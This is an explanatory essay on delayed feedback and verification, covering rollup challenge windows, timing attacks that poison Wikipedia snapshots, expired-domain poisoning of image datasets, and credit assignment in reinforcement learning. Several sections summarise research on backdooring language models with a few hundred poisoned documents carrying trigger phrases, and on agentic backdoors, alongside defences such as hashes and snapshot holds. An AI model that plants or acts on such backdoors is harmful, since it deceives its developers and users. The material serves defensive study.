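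Most of these corrections assume that future delays will resemble past ones. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) criticises this assumption for shopping, and it is riskier for fraud because criminals can influence the delay. Suppose a bank believes that victims report half of all frauds within a month, so it doubles the number reported by then. If a new scam keeps victims unaware for longer and only a quarter of frauds are reported within a month, the bank's estimate will be half the true figure. Fraud will then appear to have fallen even if the true number of frauds hasn't changed.

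### Challenge windows and the incentive to check

Some systems go further and treat silence as acceptance. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, which makes each transaction slow and expensive. An optimistic rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts only the results to the blockchain. Each result stands unless somebody disputes it within a challenge window. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) gives the usual window as seven days. Users must wait until the window closes to withdraw their money.

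Validators can rerun the transactions and compare their answer with the posted result. A validator who disputes a result puts down a deposit and loses it if the challenge fails. If the challenge succeeds, the validator receives part of the deposit of whoever posted the false result. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) notes that one honest validator is therefore enough to keep the results correct. It adds that the right length of the window depends partly on how much computation a validator has to repeat.

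Checking costs money and normally finds nothing. Suppose a validator spends C to check a batch, earns R for catching a false result, and loses L for missing one. If the submitter cheats with probability q, the validator's average return is qR − C from checking and −qL from not checking. Checking therefore pays only if q is greater than C/(R + L). *opML* (2024) derives this threshold for a system that runs machine-learning models in this way.

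If C is $1 and R + L is $1,000, the threshold is one batch in 1,000. Validators who care only about money will never catch a submitter who cheats once in 2,000 batches, because they won't check. One large theft could make such rare cheating very profitable. Increasing the reward lowers the threshold but can't bring it to zero. In this respect rollups are worse off than software registries, where security companies gain publicity from finding malicious packages.

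*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) concludes that somebody has to reward checking or punish failure to check, even when there are no errors to find. Appointing official checkers would make someone responsible but also give an attacker a few obvious people to bribe. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes testing validators at random to see whether they are paying attention, and penalizing those who fail. In its model, infrequent tests and modest penalties are enough to keep validators checking. The tests also provide evidence of checking that a week without challenges can't, because such a week looks the same whether every validator checked the result or none did.

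## Waiting before web text enters a training set

A Wikipedia edit, like a result posted by a rollup, stands unless somebody objects. Readers can tolerate this because editors undo most vandalism quickly. Developers who train language models on Wikipedia are more exposed because they normally download a snapshot. Wikimedia makes these copies of all the articles at set times. If an article contains a false sentence when Wikimedia copies it, the sentence stays in the snapshot even if an editor removes it from the site ten minutes later.

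### An edit that outlives its own reversal

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could time a malicious Wikipedia edit so that a snapshot captured it before editors removed it. At the time, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia twice a month on known dates, going through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. Anyone who studied earlier snapshots could estimate when a particular article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made shortly before then needed to survive for perhaps an hour, so even editors who reverted it promptly could be too late.

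Carlini and colleagues used the site's edit history from January 2021 to June 2022 to estimate how often this would work, which let them avoid vandalising any articles themselves. They identified reversals by the comments that editors leave when they undo a change. About half came within five minutes of the edit, but 32% took more than an hour. They combined these times with the uncertainty about when the program reaches each article, and calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles.

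The 6.5% estimate is well below 32% because the researchers counted an edit as a failure whenever it might have missed the snapshot. But they ignored rate limits and blocks, which would probably stop anyone who tried to edit hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. The estimate is therefore more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit gets through than as the share of the encyclopedia that someone could have poisoned.

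Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 were easier to attack than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Developers of multilingual models also often depend on Wikipedia more heavily than developers of English models do.

### Shuffling the snapshot or holding it

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences, both of which lengthen the time that a bad edit has to survive. One is to copy the articles in random order. If the copying takes 24 hours and nobody can predict when the program will reach an article, an edit that is reversed after 2.5 hours, which they took as the average, will probably be gone by then. They calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles.

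That average looks low beside their other figures. They also found that about a tenth of reversals take more than a day. An edit that lasts all day is certain to be copied, so those edits alone give an attacker a 10% chance of success. If the 22% of reversals that take between an hour and a day take six hours on average, copying articles in random order protects about 84% of them. It protects fewer if the attacker has spare accounts and restores the edit each time somebody removes it.

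The other defence is to hold the snapshot before releasing it. Wikimedia would copy the articles, wait, apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime, and then publish the result. The text is frozen first, so only these corrections can change it during the wait. Copying the site a day later instead would not help, because that copy would contain the day's vandalism. The corrections have to come from trusted editors, since an attacker could otherwise use the hold to delete accurate text.

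Lengthening the hold from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reversals that arrive in time from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism. The longer wait would be a very small burden on developers. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a study of how recent language models' knowledge is, lists a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 with training data that ended in October 2023, so holding the data for another day, or even another month, would hardly have mattered.

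However, the figures for both defences count only edits that somebody eventually reverted. If an attacker makes 1,000 bad edits and editors eventually revert 800, a one-day hold removes 90% of those 800, or 720. That leaves 280 bad edits in the snapshot, rather than the 100 a reader might expect from the 90% figure. The edit history also ended in June 2022, so the data omits any later reversals. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could choose quiet articles, or make changes that look valid to a human reviewer but affect a model.

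### Survival as a measure of quality

Nobody can count the falsehoods that Wikipedia's editors never find, but those they find late give some idea of the problem. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 articles that editors had deleted as hoaxes. Trusted volunteers check 95% of new articles within a day. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this check, 92% within a day and 96% within a month, but 1% lasted more than a year.

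A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. As with malicious domains, the obvious cases are caught first and the remaining ones are hard to spot. Holding new articles for an hour after the check would therefore catch most hoaxes, and extending the hold to a month would catch another 6%.

Page views were a poor substitute for checking. Hoaxes that lasted longer had collected more views before discovery, and 24 had more than 10,000. If every reader had the same small chance of exposing a hoax, the number of views before discovery would be about the same however long discovery took. Kumar and colleagues also showed people a hoax beside a genuine article and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. People were right 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A computer program was right on 86%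 of the same pairs, using clues such as the creator's editing history and how often other articles had mentioned the subject before the article existed. Both clues are available on the article's first day, so using them requires no wait.

A hoax that stays online for years can even create false evidence for itself. An invented Aboriginal god called Jar'Edo Wens stayed on Wikipedia for nine years, nine months and three days, according to the news site IOL. Kumar and colleagues mention a non-fiction book that listed him as a real deity. A reader who doubted the article in its ninth year could have checked that book and found apparent confirmation.

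Survival can be measured more carefully than by counting days. *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes an early version of a system later called WikiTrust. Authors gain reputation when a reviser keeps or builds on their work, and lose it when a reviser quickly undoes that work. Revisers with a high reputation have more influence on these scores. In the later system, text gains reputation when several different high-reputation authors revise it (de Alfaro, Pye and Adler, *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*), so a paragraph gains none from five years in which nobody edits the article.

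This measure had some predictive value. In the French Wikipedia, other authors soon undid 5.7% of all edits by registered authors but 23.9% of those by authors with low reputations, or 4.2 times the average. The comparison is fair because an author's reputation depends only on what happened before the edit. But about three-quarters of the low-reputation edits weren't quickly undone, and many of their authors were honest beginners. Adler and de Alfaro could not give beginners more trust, because authors with bad reputations could then have gained it by opening new accounts.

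Adler and de Alfaro also thought that a contribution that survived for a long time had essentially proved its quality, since every later editor had implicitly voted for it. In *Improving Wikipedia's accuracy*, Luyt, Tay and Hong tested a simpler form of this idea, a proposal to colour text by age so that readers could trust older text more. Using data from a study published in *Nature*, they traced when the errors in a group of articles first appeared. Roughly 20% of the errors were in surviving text from an article's first edit. They attributed this to early edits adding more text, and found no sign that the extra years available for correction had offset it. If old and new text contain errors at the same rate, the age of a passage has a likelihood ratio of 1.

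These results are compatible because WikiTrust predicts whether other editors will undo an edit, whereas Luyt and colleagues looked at whether the text was correct. An editor who fixes a comma in one paragraph may not have checked the date in the next, but WikiTrust would still count the date as having survived a revision.

A recent experiment suggests that many errors survive even in Wikipedia's most scrutinized articles. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT to find an error in each day's featured article for a month in 2025. Featured articles have passed a review for accuracy, and only about 0.1% of articles qualify. Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, checked the answers and found a valid error in 28 of the 31 articles, although a few were minor. In 2020, for example, an apparent vandal had changed the number of floors listed for a New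 York skyscraper, and readers and editors missed the error for five years until ChatGPT found it in minutes. ChatGPT also reported errors that weren't there, so a human needs to check each one.

### How little has to get through

A few uncaught poisoned documents might harm a model more than a few uncaught errors harm an encyclopedia's readers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach a model to write gibberish after the phrase but write normally otherwise.

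The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. In separate tests, further training on clean text weakened the effect somewhat.

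If a one-day hold on Wikipedia snapshots removes four-fifths of the vandalism that would otherwise remain, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the snapshot has to make about five times as many edits. That may well get the accounts blocked, so the hold is worth having, but the developer can't assume that a small amount of remaining vandalism is harmless.

More complicated attacks may need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied attacks on models that act as agents. Poison made up 0.1% of the training text, and the attack worked better on larger models. The paper argues that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, and that monitoring the agent's actions is more practical because nobody can guarantee clean data.

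Wikipedia is also a very small part of a model's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection that consists mostly of ordinary web pages. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the steps that turn a web page into training text.

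About 72% of the comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the collection. An attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, which automated software could do. Graf and colleagues add that some sites may have protections they couldn't detect, so the true share could be lower.

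They also measured the effect on models. With 0.001% of its training text poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to about two. So the comments can bias a model, but later training may remove most of this kind of bias.

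The filters in that test are typical of those now used for open datasets. They remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are too short or repetitive, don't appear to be in English, or score badly on an automated measure of quality. A further step removes duplicates. None of these steps checks how long the text has been online or whether anybody has reviewed it. Other curators select text by licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), for example, is an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text, but a licence isn't evidence that text is free of poison.

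Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating comments that appeared in between as riskier. A comment's age would be informative on a newspaper's site, where a moderator probably deletes spam between crawls, but not on an abandoned blog, where any comment will still be there in ten years because nobody is left to delete it. A developer using this test would need to find out which sites have active moderators, perhaps by checking whether comments ever disappear from them.

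### Old links with new owners

Some datasets become less trustworthy over time. Datasets for training image models can contain billions of pictures, and storing them all is expensive and legally risky. Many publishers therefore release only a list of links with captions, and researchers download the pictures themselves, which may happen years later. If a domain on the list has expired by then, anyone can buy it and choose which pictures researchers receive.

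Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset was on expired domains, mostly in 2022.

| Dataset | Released | Data on expired domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% |

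Older datasets generally had more expired links, though the release date is an imperfect guide. COYO-700M already had some expired links at release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning by replacing pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. When they replaced 1,000 pictures for each target, or 0.00025% of the data, the model misclassified the chosen picture for six targets out of ten. They also bought several expired domains and set them to return an error instead of a picture. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier poisoning and found no malicious case.

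The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact contents of a file. The publisher lists the hash of each picture with its link, and the researcher discards any download whose hash differs. An attacker can't produce a different picture with the same hash, so the check works regardless of who owns the domain or how much time has passed.

Another drawback of requiring matching hashes is that it excludes pictures with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M files from 2018 and downloaded the same links again in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had probably resized or compressed most of the other 1.8 million. A researcher who required matching hashes would have lost nearly two-thirds of the surviving pictures to exclude a handful of possible fakes. Some looser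 hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the datasets began to include hashes, and the most popular download program added an option to check them. The LAION-400M publishers made the check optional because many users preferred a more accurate model to a more secure one. Some researchers check only that a link still works. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes sampling pictures this way from a LAION collection after many of the originals had disappeared. This avoids dead links, but a link can also work after its domain has changed owners.

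A hash also proves only that a picture is the one the publisher saw. LAION-5B, released in 2022, turned out to contain links to suspected child sexual abuse material. Hashes would have confirmed that those pictures were the original ones. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the publisher later replaced the dataset with a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs, down from 5.85 billion. The dataset improved over time because people examined it and the publisher acted on what they found.

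### Text from before the chatbots

An old copy of a web page is much safer than an old link to it. If an archive saved the page in 2021 and has kept the file unchanged, nobody can poison that copy now. Its text also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A developer might want text from before then because a model trained on other models' output can pick up their mistakes and habits.

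Recent text with the same guarantee is getting harder to find. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the web pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI, and that the share is growing faster each year. Among the pages ChatGPT cited in answering one set of questions, a detector classed 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, according to *RAG Collapse* (2026). Detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI text, so the increase is probably better evidence than either percentage alone.

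*DatedGPT* (2026) aims to build models that know nothing about events after a given year, so that researchers can test them fairly on predicting those events. To enforce the cutoff strictly, it sorts web pages by the date a crawler saved them, because a page saved in 2015 can't describe what happened in 2016. It creates a separate training set for each year from 2013 to 2024, with about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per year.

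The harder part is the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. People or newer models wrote the usual examples recently, so the answers may include knowledge from after the model's cutoff date. *DatedGPT* therefore draws its examples from the dated pages. A developer who wanted a model free of chatbot text would have the same problem, because even if every web page predated 2022, the model could still learn a chatbot's habits from its instruction examples.

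Training only on old text leaves a model's knowledge out of date. A model trained only on text from before late 2022 would know nothing of later elections, medicines or software. Outdated knowledge can cause trouble even when the training data is much more recent, as it did for the coding agents that declared outdated packages from memory. Commercial developers evidently consider this drawback too serious to accept. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists stated cutoffs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and for the main training of xAI's Grok 4.7.

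A model's knowledge may also become sparse before its stated cutoff. *LLMLagBench* compares developers' stated cutoffs with its own estimates of when models' knowledge drops off. Meta gives December 2023 for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but the estimate is March 2023. For the version of GPT-4o mentioned above, the two dates match. One likely reason for the gaps is that people keep writing about events for years, so at any cutoff the least text exists about the latest months. A model with a cutoff in late 2022 might therefore have rather poor knowledge of 2022.

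Old text also preserves mistakes that people have since corrected. Editors discovered in March 2015 that the god Jar'Edo Wens was a hoax, so a Wikipedia snapshot from 2014 still presents him as real. A developer could fix this for Wikipedia by extending the hold from a day to several years, starting from the old snapshot and applying the deletions and corrections that trusted editors have made since. This is feasible because Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, although some of the corrections may contain AI-written text. Most other websites keep no public record of their corrections, so a developer would have to compare old and new copies of each page and guess which changes were corrections.

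## Delayed rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model creates its own examples by acting, whereas web text exists before a developer collects it. The model can't learn from an example until a reward arrives, and that reward can be delayed by many actions or by a long time. A chess program that plays against itself may finish an 80-move game in a second, so its opening move earns a reward 80 moves later but only a second later. An online advertiser knows which advert led to a purchase but may not hear of the purchase for two days, by which time it has chosen adverts for a million other people.

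Faster computers help the chess program by letting it play more games, but they don't make the advertiser's customers decide any sooner.

### Discounting and credit assignment

One complete run of a task, such as a game of chess, is an episode. At each step, the learner tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current action, r₂ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a reward of 100 at that distance counts for less than a reward of 1 now. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight to 61%.

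Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it reduces the noise from distant events that have little to do with the current action. In tasks that do end, a developer can set the discount factor γ to 1 so that late rewards count fully. The learning algorithm still has to determine which of many actions produced the rewards, a problem known as credit assignment.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, starts on this problem before the episode ends. After each step, it adjusts its estimate of the previous position's value towards the reward just received plus its estimate for the new position. This is called bootstrapping because the method uses one estimate to correct another.

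Suppose an agent walks down a corridor of 100 steps and finds a reward of 1 at the end. Its estimates of future reward all start at zero. The first walk changes only the estimate for the last step, because every earlier step leads to a position whose estimate is still zero. The second walk also changes the estimate for the step before that, and the change takes 100 walks to reach the start. If each update moves an estimate only a tenth of the way to its target, to reduce the effect of noise, the estimate at the start needs about 1,000 walks to get halfway to the right value.

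Plain averaging, in which the nth walk closes 1/n of the gap, needs far more walks, and each extra step of delay multiplies the number by about 2.7. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates can grow exponentially with the delay. A common improvement passes part of each correction directly to earlier steps, but that part shrinks with distance. If 90% survives each step back, a position 100 steps earlier receives about 0.003% of the correction.

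The main alternative, Monte Carlo learning, waits until the episode ends and credits each action with the whole return that followed it. A delayed reward is then credited to the first action after a single episode, but so are the effects of everything else that happened. Suppose one opening move adds 1 to the return, and 100 later chance events each add or subtract 1. Those events give the return a standard deviation of 10, so the learner would need about 800 episodes with each opening before the difference in their average returns was twice its standard error. With 200 chance events, it would need about 1,600.

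### How RUDDER moves the reward

RUDDER deals with a late reward by moving it to the steps that made it predictable. It collects complete episodes, records the return of each, and trains a neural network with a memory to predict an episode's final return after each step. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction.

In a chess game with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the network's prediction might be 0.5 from the first move until a blunder lowers it to 0.1. If the player then loses, the new rewards are 0.5 for the first move, −0.4 for the blunder and −0.1 at the end, with zeros in between. They add up to 0, the original reward. If the predictions are wrong, a correction at the end of the episode keeps the total the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the best strategy therefore stays the same too, even when the network predicts poorly.

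A network that predicts well makes learning much faster. If its predictions are perfect, no action changes the expected value of later rewards, so the learner can judge an action by its average immediate reward. It no longer needs to pass estimates back along the episode or average over everything that happens afterwards.

The final board already shows who won, so the network could predict the result from that board alone and never learn to recognise the blunder. To discourage this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave the network the differences between successive steps instead of complete positions.

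One RUDDER experiment, Trace-Back, tests whether a learner can give up a small reward now for a larger one later. An agent makes 20 moves on a 15 × 15 grid. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 immediately but receives 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing more. The remaining 18 moves are random whatever the agent chooses, and they delay the bonus without affecting it. Once the network has learned that the opening predicts the bonus, RUDDER moves the 150 to the opening, so the agent immediately receives 100 for going up and then right, compared with 50 for any other opening. Over 100 trials, RUDDER learned the right opening significantly faster than temporal-difference methods and several older ways of adding intermediate rewards.

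Trace-Back was designed to be hard for those older methods. RUDDER's results on ordinary tasks were less impressive. Adding it to a standard learner raised final scores on 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered them on 23. The improvement was larger on four games, including Bowling, that Arjona-Medina and colleagues had selected for their long delays. They warn that training the network takes extra time, which is wasted if rewards are prompt, and that bad predictions can create misleading rewards.

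Later methods divide the return in different ways. In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut each episode in two at a random point and train a network to give the parts rewards that add up to the total. Repeating this with many cuts yields a reward for each step.

### Credit assignment for language-model agents

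Language-model agents have long episodes and often receive a reward only at the end, based on whether they succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on this problem and put a typical episode at 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one message or tool call and the response to it. In one setup for fixing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task.

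A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs each task several times and compares each run's final reward with the group's average. Every turn in a run receives the same credit. A wrong tool call at turn 3 can therefore penalize dozens of good turns that follow it. If every run in the group fails, the final rewards don't show which run was better.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea much like RUDDER's to agents that search for the answer to a question. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model estimates how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has read so far. The call earns credit if its result raises this estimate and loses credit if it lowers it. These credits also add up to the total change in the estimate over the run, so an agent can't earn more by making useless calls.

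A search may return only a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore credit each call with a share of the progress made over the next few calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, their method raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model to 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 42.6% and 36.4%. Counting progress too many calls ahead lowered the smaller model's score to 28.9%, below GRPO's. These were single training runs, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

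This method needs a short, known answer, so for open-ended work a developer can ask another model to judge each turn. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove a song from every playlist. The agent deletes it from one playlist but overlooks another that it has already seen. The judge records both facts, and fixed rules give 0.5 for the progress and −0.6 for ignoring known information, a total of −0.1. If the agent breaks a central requirement of the task, its credit for that turn is −0.9, whatever else it achieved.

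Adding these turn-level credits to GRPO raised the average score across several tests from 46.3 to 50.4 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 55.2 to 65.1 for a 9-billion-parameter one. But more detailed credit doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues also tested two rival methods that assign credit by turn, and with the smaller model both did worse than plain GRPO, scoring 40.5 and 44.5.

Waiting before judging a turn also had mixed results. Zhong and colleagues compared a judge given only the five preceding turns with one also given the next five. When the judge was given the agent's actions without its written reasoning, the later turns raised the share of completed tasks from 51.3% to 54.5%. When the reasoning was included, the later turns lowered the share from 51.5% to 49.7%, perhaps because the extra text distracted the judge from the turn it was judging.

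*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that assigns credit to actions after the episode ends. It shows the model a successful outcome and calculates the probability the model then gives each action it took. Actions with a probability above the run's average receive extra credit. The success rate was 73.8% on a simulated shopping site, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, and 91.4% on simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO.

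None of these methods observes what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Estimates for single steps are also noisy, since the result depends on later actions and on luck. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of a step's estimate when most of the variation seems to come from later events.

More data can't always solve the problem, as Zhang shows with a small mathematical example. In concrete terms, suppose a server has a hidden fault in half of an agent's runs. The agent restarts the server in exactly those runs, because of a warning that the log omits, and every run succeeds. Perhaps each restart prevented a failure and restarting a healthy server is harmless, which would make restarting a good habit. Or perhaps the runs with the fault would have succeeded without a restart, and restarting a healthy server would have ruined the run. The log is the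 same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it whether restarting deserves positive or negative credit. To find out, the developer could restore the server to its earlier state and try both restarting it and leaving it alone.

### Learning while verdicts are still on their way

The advertiser knows which decision each purchase belongs to, but must keep making decisions before the results of earlier ones arrive. Researchers study this as a repeated choice between K options over T rounds. Each option has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round, and the learner eventually finds out the loss of only the option it chose. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight.

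The effect of delay depends on where the losses come from. In the stochastic setting, each option's losses come from a fixed probability distribution. In the adversarial setting, they can follow any sequence, including one designed to mislead the learner. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems but multiplies it in adversarial ones.

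Their method for the adversarial setting runs several copies of an ordinary learner. Each copy makes a choice and then sits out until it learns the result. If results take two days, a learner that makes one choice a day needs three copies. One decides on Monday and again on Thursday, another on Tuesday and Friday, and so on. No copy ever experiences a delay, but each learns from only a third of the rounds. With a constant delay of d rounds there are d + 1 copies, so if an ordinary learner's regret over n rounds is at most f(n), the regret of the whole group is at most

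(d + 1) × f(T/(d + 1))

For a learner whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, this multiplies regret by √(d + 1), or about ten for a delay of 100 rounds.

Researchers later found methods with a better guarantee, in which the number of options and the delay contribute separately. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give the best possible adversarial regret, apart from constants and logarithms, as

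√(TK) + √D

where D is the sum of all the delays. With 10,000 rounds, 10 options and a delay of 100 rounds, √(TK) is about 316. D is a million, so √D is 1,000. The total is about 1,316, whereas the method of separate copies gives about 3,200.

For stochastic losses, regret without delay grows only with the logarithm of T. Delay adds roughly the number of results missing at any one time multiplied by the average gap between an option and the best one. If nine of the ten options are each worse than the best by 0.2, the average gap over all ten is 0.18. With 100 results always missing, delay adds about 18 to the regret, however long the learner continues.

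| Rounds | Adversarial, without delay | Added by delay | Stochastic, without delay | Added by delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 316 | 1,000 | 414 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,162 | 10,000 | 622 | 18 |

These figures omit constants, so they are better for showing how each source of loss grows than for comparing the two settings. In the adversarial setting, a hundred times as many rounds makes both terms ten times larger. The loss per round from delay falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but delay still adds about three times as much loss as having to explore ten options. In the stochastic setting, a long-running learner can practically ignore the delay.

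Old results stay useful when the options don't change, so a learner that gets all its feedback 100 rounds late just starts learning 100 rounds late. If the best option can change, the learner may find out that an option was good just as it stops being good. An opponent who changes the losses every 100 rounds can exploit this indefinitely. A fraud team that receives its labels after three months is in a similar position if criminals change their methods every two months.

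A learner can compare itself with the best option at each moment instead of the best single option overall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback*, quote a bound of √(dT(P + 1)) for this harder comparison, where d is the longest delay, T is the number of rounds and P is the total distance that the best decision moves. A longer delay therefore raises the bound more when the best decision moves further. With 10,000 rounds and a delay of 100, the bound is 1,000 if the best decision never moves and 2,000 if P is 3.

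A few extremely late results needn't ruin the guarantee, because the learner can ignore those rounds and lose at most 1 on each. This assumes that the learner knows which results are missing. Joulani and colleagues' learner does, because every result arrives with its round number. A bank waiting for fraud labels can't tell which are missing, because an unreported fraud looks the same as an honest payment.

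### When the environment reacts to the learner

All the results in the table assume that the learner's choices do not affect the loss attached to each option. The word "adversarial" is misleading here, because Schlisselberg and colleagues' opponent fixes the whole sequence of losses in advance and cannot react to the learner the way fraudsters, customers and competitors do.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, showed that ordinary regret can be meaningless when the environment reacts to the learner's past choices. Suppose a shop's opening price is so high that its only customer leaves for good. Ordinary regret compares what the shop earns each day with what another price would have earned that same day. After the first day no price would earn anything, so the shop's regret is zero, even though a fair opening price would have kept the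 customer. Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner's results with what would have happened if it had made the better choice from the start and the environment had reacted to that choice.

No learner can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because a single early mistake may have permanent consequences. Such a guarantee is possible if the environment reacts only to the learner's most recent actions. The learner then keeps each choice for a batch of rounds and learns from the average loss. The first few results in a batch still reflect the environment's reaction to the previous choice, and the rest reflect its reaction to the current one. A bank that changes its fraud rules every morning, for example, may never learn how criminals respond to any of them. With a suitable batch length, policy regret over T rounds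 grows as T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the batches are about 100 rounds long and regret is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a learner whose regret grows as √T in an environment that doesn't react (again omitting constants).

Delay can also make people more honest. A regular customer who knows that a shop is learning from its sales might refuse a fair price today to get a lower one tomorrow. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, considered holding each response back from the learner for D rounds. Lying then brings no benefit until those rounds have passed. If the customer discounts the future by γ per round and can gain at most 1 in any round, the most that a lie can be worth is

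γᴰ/(1 − γ)

For a customer with a discount factor of 0.9, a lie could be worth 10 without a delay but only about 0.05 with a delay of 50 rounds, so the customer might as well answer honestly. For a more patient customer, with a factor of 0.99, a lie could still be worth 60 after the same delay, and reducing that to 0.05 would take a delay of about 760 rounds. A customer who doesn't discount the future would have no reason to stop lying. This kind of delay works because the customer is impatient, and nobody has to inspect anything during the wait. The drawback is that the shop also learns more slowly from honest customers.

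### Early measurements in place of late ones

When the final outcome, or people's judgment of it in hindsight, takes years to arrive, a learner may have to use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a late one. For example, doctors use blood pressure to judge drugs meant to prevent strokes.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Surrogate Index* how to combine several early measurements to estimate a treatment's effect on a late outcome. The method needs an experiment that recorded the early measurements, and a separate set of older records that contains both them and the late outcome. Researchers use the older records to learn how the early measurements predict the late outcome. They then predict the late outcome for everyone in the experiment and compare the average predictions for people who did and did not receive the treatment.

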